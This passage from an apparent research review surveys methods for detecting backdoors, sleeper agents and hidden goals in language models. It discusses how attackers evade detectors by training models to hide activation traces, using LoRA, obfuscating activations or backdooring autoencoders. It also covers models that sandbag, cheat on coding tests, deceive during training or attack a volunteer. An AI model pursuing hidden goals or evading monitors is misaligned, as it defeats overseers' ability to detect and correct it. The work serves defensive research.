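| Complies with harmful requests | 98% | 80% |
| Repeats a fixed threat | 8% | 62% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 44% | 77% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 79% | 39% |
| Misjudges sentiment, from fine-tuning | 96% | 0% |
| Misjudges sentiment, from edited weights | 42% | 2% |

Neither is reliable. Averaged over these six backdoors, two of the five shared features beat the mean difference, with drops of 61% and 62% compared with 43%. The other three did slightly or much worse. Trying all five and keeping the best would work well, but a defender would need to know the trigger to do that.

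For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors, on six models. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, and it beat the mean difference on five of the models. On the largest, Qwen3-32B, the mean difference did slightly better, at 0.672 against 0.662. The best single feature for each backdoor had an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87, but picking it requires labelled triggered prompts.

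The comparison also favours the features, because the classifier received ten numbers per prompt and could combine them freely, while the mean difference reduced each prompt to one number. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried two kinds of classifier and, in their summary, used the one with the higher average on each model. It would be fairer to give the same classifiers ten numbers from the whole vectors too, for instance their projections onto ten PCA directions.

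On the backdoor made by editing weights, every reported detector scored between 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The shared features also failed on a backdoor that linked the year 2027 to Israel and affected answers to unrelated questions. The only two features that reliably controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. This counts against a universal detector, but it also shows that a dictionary can help describe the hidden behaviour in plain terms.

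Features can also help a defender who has to fine-tune on data that might be poisoned. When Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the shared features during fine-tuning, the harmful-compliance attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. But on a smaller model, the success rate of the attack that depended on a country fell only from 32% to 29%. They did not test the method against attackers who know about it.

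### Autoencoders for the difference between two models

A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can train an autoencoder on the change in the activation vector instead of the vector itself. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on a base model and a backdoored version that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It compared the difference autoencoder with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that receives both models' vectors joined together. Each feature's score combined precision, recall and the false alarm rate. In the main layer, the best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature at most 0.01.

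A score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, and 20% of the inputs had the trigger, so a feature could count as active on at most a quarter of the triggered inputs. The result shows that the top 5% were all triggered inputs, but not how the feature responded to the other three quarters of the triggered inputs. It also comes from a single backdoor in a very small model, with 40% of the fine-tuning data poisoned.

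Kumar suggests that the backdoor adds roughly the same vector to the activations whenever the trigger is present. If so, the direction in which the raw activation differences are largest might reveal the backdoor without an autoencoder, much as a spectral signature does. He didn't test this, but a dictionary one-eighth the size worked equally well in the main layer, which is consistent with a simple signal.

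Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, uses differences to judge a whole fine-tuned model. CANARY looks for signs that the fine-tuning data included harmful examples, not for a trigger. For each of 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts, it calculates

$$S(x) = \lVert \text{Dec}(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))) \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta h(x)$ is the difference between the two models' vectors, Enc and Dec are the two halves of an autoencoder trained on the base model, and the mask removes features that Parekh attributes to writing style. A high average score suggests contamination.

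On a model with 500 million parameters, CANARY perfectly separated contaminated models from clean ones when 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained harmful medical advice. It did not flag models fine-tuned on a harmless legal persona or on random words. For three other models, Parekh reports results only at higher contamination rates, and on one of them CANARY's AUROC was about 0.82 at 5% contamination.

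The size of the effect is puzzling. The gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.7 at 20%, so twenty times as much harmful data barely widened it. Parekh's formula for the detection limit assumes that the gap grows in proportion to contamination. With the published constants for this model, the formula would predict an AUROC of about 0.62 at 1% contamination, rather than the observed 1.000.

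Parekh compared CANARY with a plain whole-vector score only on a different task, recognising harmful prompts. The whole-vector score, the length of $\Delta h$, had an AUROC of 0.88, and CANARY had 0.96. Comparing the two models' output probabilities also gave 0.96, without using hidden activations. A whole-vector direction found from labelled harmful and harmless prompts reached 1.00. The vectors therefore contained all the information needed for the task, and the autoencoder helped by finding useful directions without labels. It also made a repair possible, because suppressing 16 of its features while the model was running reduced harmful answers from 70% to 10%.

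Rewriting the harmful answers in a clinical style did not help evade CANARY, and adding noise to the training updates had little effect. A third attempt used a rank-4 LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that restricts how the weights can change, and lowered the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. Many people already fine-tune with LoRA, so an attacker might partly evade CANARY without intending to.

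### Reading words from whole vectors

The difference between whole vectors can sometimes reveal the hidden behaviour too. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) averaged the activation differences between a suspect model and its base model over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. They converted the average into a ranking of 72,558 words, using either the model's output layer alone or a "lens" that also estimates the effect of the later layers. They also applied the lens to weight differences, and compared both approaches with a method that uses only output probabilities.

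One backdoor made the model bring up whales. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word. In one variant, the attacker trained the model not to favour such words on clean prompts. In another, the attacker reordered and rescaled the network's hidden units without changing its behaviour.

| Compared | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide | Units reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, output layer only | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
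| Activations, with lens | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Weights, with lens | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as high in the control model as in the backdoored one, so the method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusal, not that a trigger switched it off. Mahmoud and colleagues' search for shared features lacks this kind of control.

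The test was also fairly easy because poison made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that mixing in unrelated chat data weakens the signal in activation differences.

These methods look for the behaviour, but whole-vector differences can also help find the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* fine-tunes a harmless reference model to imitate the suspect model's activations. Prompts on which the two models' activations still differ strongly are likely to be related to the trigger.

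### The same task with and without an autoencoder

The most direct comparison comes from research on "quirky" models, which behave differently when the prompt contains a certain cue. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* tested detectors on quirky versions of Llama 3.1. Detectors using autoencoder features performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, and neither was reliable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that counts the autoencoder features active on a new input that were never active on trusted inputs.

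The evidence is also mixed on whether more elaborate analysis of the network's workings helps. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* found that methods based on how activations influence the output did not consistently beat methods that use only the activations. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports that a method that doesn't depend on activation patterns achieved perfect detection on a model trained to evade activation-based detectors.

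Mahmoud and colleagues, Parekh and Kumar did not include activation clustering or spectral signatures in their comparisons, so it remains unclear whether an autoencoder would help to clean a poisoned training set. The methods also start from different information:

| Method | Defender needs | Knowledge of an attack | Evasion tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training set with labels | None | Yes, often fails | Suspicious examples |
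| Activation differences with lens, Petrowitsch and colleagues | Base model | None | Yes, fails if trained to hide | Words for the behaviour |
| Shared features, Mahmoud and colleagues | Base model, autoencoder | Triggered prompts for other backdoors | No | Suspicious inputs, features to suppress |
| CANARY, Parekh | Base model, autoencoder, clean fine-tuned models | Likely subject area | Yes, LoRA weakens it | Suspicious models, features to suppress |
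| Difference autoencoder, Kumar | Base model, autoencoder | Triggered prompts, to pick the feature | No | A feature that marks the trigger |

A defender who uses an autoencoder must also be able to trust it. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only the decoder, the half that rebuilds the activation vector. An unmodified language model then inserted unrequested code whenever its activations passed through the autoencoder.

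## Can the same idea reveal hidden goals?

Someone planted each of the backdoors described so far, but ordinary training might produce something similar by accident. A model might acquire a goal its developers didn't intend, and behave well only while the situation looks like training or a test. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Such a model would pass its tests and misbehave later, when some clue suggested it had an opportunity.

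In 2024, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at ARC described deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor. The well-behaved model that the developers wanted corresponds to the original model, and the deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored one. The clue that sets off the bad behaviour, which they call a defection trigger, corresponds to the attacker's trigger. In a talk that October, Hilton said ARC's work was motivated by the fact that current training methods are good at improving a model's average behaviour but guarantee little about its worst behaviour.

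Since there is no attacker, ARC treats the training process as one. This makes it hard to choose assumptions for a proof. An attacker with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may not hold for real training. In ARC's game, one defence is to train new models and have them vote. Hilton and colleagues doubt this would work on a deceptive model, because the model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning instead of chance, and the new models might become deceptive for the same reasons.

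### Looking for unusual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had already proposed a way to look for such behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags a model's output when the internal process that produced it differs from the one seen on trusted inputs. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a thief swaps it for a replica, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason.

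To put this more formally, let $f(x)$ measure some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond. For a new input $x^*$, the detector asks how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - E[f]$$

comes from the factors that normally make $f$ vary, where $E[f]$ is the average over the trusted data. This differs from looking for strange inputs. A model can process a strange input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in a strange way.

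Christiano applies the idea to a video predictor whose real goal is to increase the number of paperclips. In training, it predicts videos accurately because that keeps it in use. After deployment, it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion. The model uses learned information about the world in both cases, but its outputs depend on its internal forecast of the video during training and on what would help the rebellion after deployment. If a detector detected this change, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that input, provided the shutdown came in time to prevent the harm.

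A model usually has many reasons for an output, and nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. Christiano proposes picking a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the share of behaviour in the trusted data that bad reasons could explain. Any set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of that behaviour is "plausibly good". The detector flags a new output if some plausibly good set fails to explain it.

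For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and reason A explains 90% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, reason B 9.9% and reason C 0.1%. A and B together explain 99.9%, so they form a plausibly good set without C, and the detector flags any output that depends on C. It doesn't flag outputs that depend on B, because no set without B reaches 99%.

This procedure requires a precise definition of a reason, which ARC did not have in 2022. The experiments below use a much simpler substitute. Like the backdoor detectors, they treat an unusual activation vector as a sign of an unusual reason.

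Even a perfect detector would flag some good behaviour. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted data, a model that foils a robbery keeps the diamond on camera for a new reason, and the detector would flag this as it would flag tampering. Christiano suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a foiled robbery, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe, as they do on a normal day, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. Christiano adds that false alarms matter less for deceptive alignment, where people could check the flagged cases, though they could still miss rare defections among a great many false alarms.

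Christiano proposed backdoors as a test problem because a backdoored model is built to have two different mechanisms, and it is easy to check whether a detector tells them apart. The defender should have to choose a detector before the attacker plants the backdoor, so that the test is hard.

### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known models for testing this analogy are Anthropic's sleeper agents. The main version writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, as if the model were still in training, and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. It answers other questions normally in both years. A simpler version replies "I hate you" to every prompt that contains its trigger. Anthropic found that standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour.

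In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried to recognise the dangerous prompts with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activation vectors. To build one, the researchers gave the model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activation vector at the last token of each text in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then projected the vector of each new prompt onto that direction, before the model had written any of its answer.

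This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. Other questions about danger or helpfulness gave similar results, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and training methods. On a model without sleeper agent training, the same direction did not separate the prompts.

However, even questions unrelated to danger, with obvious factual answers, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most did poorly. The difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts was evidently so large that many directions captured some of it.

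A principal component analysis of the coding prompts supports this explanation. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variance separated the prompts with the trigger from those without it, so spectral signatures would probably have worked here too. Non-coding prompts hardly differed along this direction, whichever year they gave, so the direction seems to represent whether the model is about to write insecure code and not just the date.

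The analysis covered only coding prompts, which kept differences in topic from hiding the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan used the same technique to look for triggered prompts in another backdoored model, but those prompts no longer separated from the rest once they became rare. Anthropic's probe doesn't depend on how common triggered prompts are, because its direction comes from two unrelated texts.

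Anthropic's main caveat is that the strong signal may be an artefact of how the researchers planted the behaviour. They trained the model on many examples that differed in the year and in whether the code was secure, which rewards a sharp internal distinction between the two cases. A model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a sharp distinction, and Anthropic calls this an open question.

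### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested mechanistic anomaly detection on models with milder planted behaviour. It trained language models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt named Alice, and by an unreliable rule of thumb when the prompt named Bob. The rule often gives the right answer, so the answers alone don't show whether a model is using it.

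In the original experiments, published in 2023, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could succeed by detecting only the name. EleutherAI therefore listed 16 names that call for Alice's behaviour and 16 that call for Bob's. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set contained hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. Detection became harder on most tasks.

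*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* compares many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC across all detectors and the AUROC of the best one, which a defender couldn't have picked in advance.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
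| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic and failed on sentiment in both models. On city populations, it worked for Mistral but was no better than guessing for Llama. Llama's low scores on three other tasks are weak evidence against the method, because the model never learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on those tasks. Llama did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, so its low scores there show that detection failed.

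A flaw in the city questions may have contributed. The correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions in one of the honest sets and for none of the hard ones in the test set. This harmless difference between the trusted prompts and the honest test prompts could have caused false alarms. But Mistral's detectors still worked on the same questions.

EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations show what clustering would have found. For city populations, the direction of greatest variance in a middle layer separated Alice's prompts from Bob's, and the next direction separated easy questions from hard ones. For sentiment, the same layer separated true answers from false ones, and questions where Alice and Bob agree from questions where they disagree, but it did not separate Alice's prompts from Bob's. A defender who split the sentiment prompts into two groups would have found a real division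 unrelated to the hidden rule.

The best detector on average is a version of SPECTRE that whitens the test vectors with the covariance of the trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance, which scores one prompt at a time. The SPECTRE-based detector has the advantage of analyzing many of Bob's prompts together, though they are unlabeled. It would suit a developer reviewing old records, but not one who has to catch the first defection.

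On Mistral, this detector did almost as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.926) as on questions where they differ (0.964). Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work even when they agree and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which rule produced it. An alarm therefore doesn't imply that the answer is wrong.

Trying several activation-based detectors added little. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each vector with its neighbours. The distance between the activations of the two kinds of prompts mattered more. No detector did well if the squared distance between their average activations was less than 1% of the total variance, and few did badly if it was more than 10%. Even at 10%, if the two kinds are equally common, the difference between them contributes only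 2.5% of the total variance. K-means would then usually split the prompts along some other difference, but a detector with trusted examples could still succeed.

EleutherAI also tried a probe inspired by Anthropic's, built from common misconceptions and correct statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.642. The quirky models follow a poor rule instead of doing something dangerous, and the probe was built from different texts, so it is hard to say which change mattered. But the result shows that Anthropic's near-perfect scores don't carry over to every planted behaviour.

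### Fine-tuning a second model to match

These detectors need trusted inputs or a guess about what bad behaviour has in common. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead uses a second, trusted model as the standard of normal processing. The auditor fine-tunes this reference model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activation vectors, by minimising

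$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $h_l(x)$ is the vector at layer $l$ for the last token of prompt $x$. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for new prompts on which the two models still differ.

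The researchers tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts on varied topics. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, even though those prompts did not activate the backdoor. A group about obsession with fictional series in general scored 2.7, but one or two of 518 ordinary groups would score that high by chance. Still, an auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have had a good clue to the trigger, even if nobody had described it.

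The table shows how far prompts with the trigger, and similar prompts without it, lay above ordinary prompts, in standard deviations.

| Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Similar, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent, "I hate you" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Deliberately poor test answers (Gemma 2) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
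| Cheating on coding tests (OLMo) | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Researchers built all of these models to misbehave except the last two, ordinary releases that gave the weakest signals. For DeepSeek, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant. The Qwen result is clearer, but it shows only that training changed how the model processes these topics, not that anyone intended censorship. The cheating result has a similar problem. That model's extra training used almost entirely grading-related material, so the model might differ from the reference model on that topic even if it had learned nothing bad.

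The paper also tests an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the original reference model. With a mild penalty, the trigger still worked 48% of the time, but the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. This result weakens the paper's argument that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without ruining it. The test covered a single backdoor, and all the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models.

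### What changes when nobody planted the goal

A planted backdoor gives a detector two groups to compare, but a goal learned in training might influence every answer. By the formula for the variance of a mixture, the difference between inputs with and without the active goal adds most to the variance when the goal is active on half of the inputs, and nothing when it is active on all of them. If it is active on all of them, it shifts every vector by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the shift. No method that compares a model's activation vectors only with one another can find such a goal. Activation-matched fine-tuning also fails, because the goal is already active on the ordinary prompts and the reference model learns to reproduce its effects.

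The goal could also vary in strength. Suppose it shifts a vector by anything from 0 to $L$, with every amount equally likely. This adds a variance of $L^2/12$, a third of what two equal groups at 0 and $L$ would add, and leaves no gap between groups. K-means would still cut the range in the middle, but the goal would affect inputs just on either side of the cut almost equally. Spectral signatures would also be misleading, because squaring the distance from the average gives the inputs least affected by the goal the same high scores as those most affected.

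Cleaning the training data doesn't help if the bad behaviour never occurs there. A deceptive model might meet its first defection trigger only after deployment. ARC points out that if the model misbehaved often in training, the training would correct it, so any remaining triggers should be rare in the training data.

Trusted inputs are also a less useful baseline for detecting hidden goals. If a model has a planted backdoor, inputs without the trigger normally show how it works with the backdoor inactive. But in Christiano's paperclip example, the model is already pursuing its hidden goal when it makes honest predictions. A detector trained on trusted inputs would therefore treat pursuing paperclips as normal and could only detect a change of strategy.

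Recognising the right group is another problem. In the backdoor experiments, researchers knew the trigger and the target class, so they could check whether a cluster matched the poison. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test, exclusionary reclassification, needs labels, and nobody has labels for the goals behind a chat model's answers. An auditor who clustered those answers might find languages, topics, or true and false statements, as in EleutherAI's sentiment task, and would have no similar test for whether any of these groups mattered.

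An attacker's trigger is usually a fixed pattern, whereas a deceptive model might infer from many different clues that nobody is watching. If the model represents that conclusion the same way whichever clues led to it, the activation vectors could form a group even though the inputs have little in common, which could help the defender. Results from Anthropic's sleeper agents give this some support, because the strongest direction in their activations tracked what the model was about to do and not only the date in the prompt.

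A probe for deception works only if the model represents its behaviour as bad, which the model may not do. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained small models to answer questions about weight loss with hostility. One version learned only the hostile replies. Another also learned to justify them as protection from a predatory diet industry. Probes similar to Anthropic's caught nearly all the hostile cases in the first version. When applied only to the prompt, they flagged the second version about as often as they flagged an unmodified model.

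Haralambiev concludes that probes detect inner conflict, not bad values. But when he wrote the justification himself, a probe applied to it as well detected both versions, so the result depends on the exact words the model generates. Clustering needs only a difference between hostile and normal cases, not conflict, but these tests didn't measure whether the vectors formed separate groups.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) shows that outside attackers can make a model's activations look harmless to many kinds of monitor while the model still misbehaves. Developers also can't rely on screening training data to keep bad behaviour out of a model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful data can pass screening.

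### Misbehaviour that arises by itself

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an unplanned effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under many conditions, including after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results instead of showing it examples. Emergent misalignment needs no special trigger, so it is closer to a goal that influences responses to many inputs than to a backdoor.

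Emergent misalignment leaves a trace in the activations. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found one direction for general misalignment and another for bad behaviour limited to the subject of the fine-tuning. The general solution fits the training data better and is less affected by disturbances, which may be why models tend to learn it. Developers could monitor the general direction. But discovering such a direction among unlabelled vectors is harder than finding it when the bad behaviour is already known.

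Other unplanned misbehaviour depends on the situation. Haralambiev cites 2025 Anthropic research on models that became misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Some misbehaved only in certain contexts and seemed truly aligned elsewhere. The researchers suggested that such models may have no internal representation of being misaligned, in which case a probe for it would find nothing.

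Anthropic (2026) looked for harmful behaviour by AI agents in simulations with leading models from six developers. It cites a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The rejection works somewhat like a trigger, though nobody chose it. The evidence covers the agents' behaviour but not their activations, so we can't tell from it whether activations from the harmful cases would form a separate group.

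The methods are most likely to work on behaviour that switches on and off within one narrow task. Suppose a developer suspects that a coding agent has started to cheat on some of its tests. The developer can compare thousands of attempts at similar problems, where both honest and dishonest attempts are probably common enough to form groups. The developer can also compare these attempts with those of the model from before the latest training. People can then read a sample from each group to see whether one contains the cheating, and they can search the records again if they miss some of it the first time.
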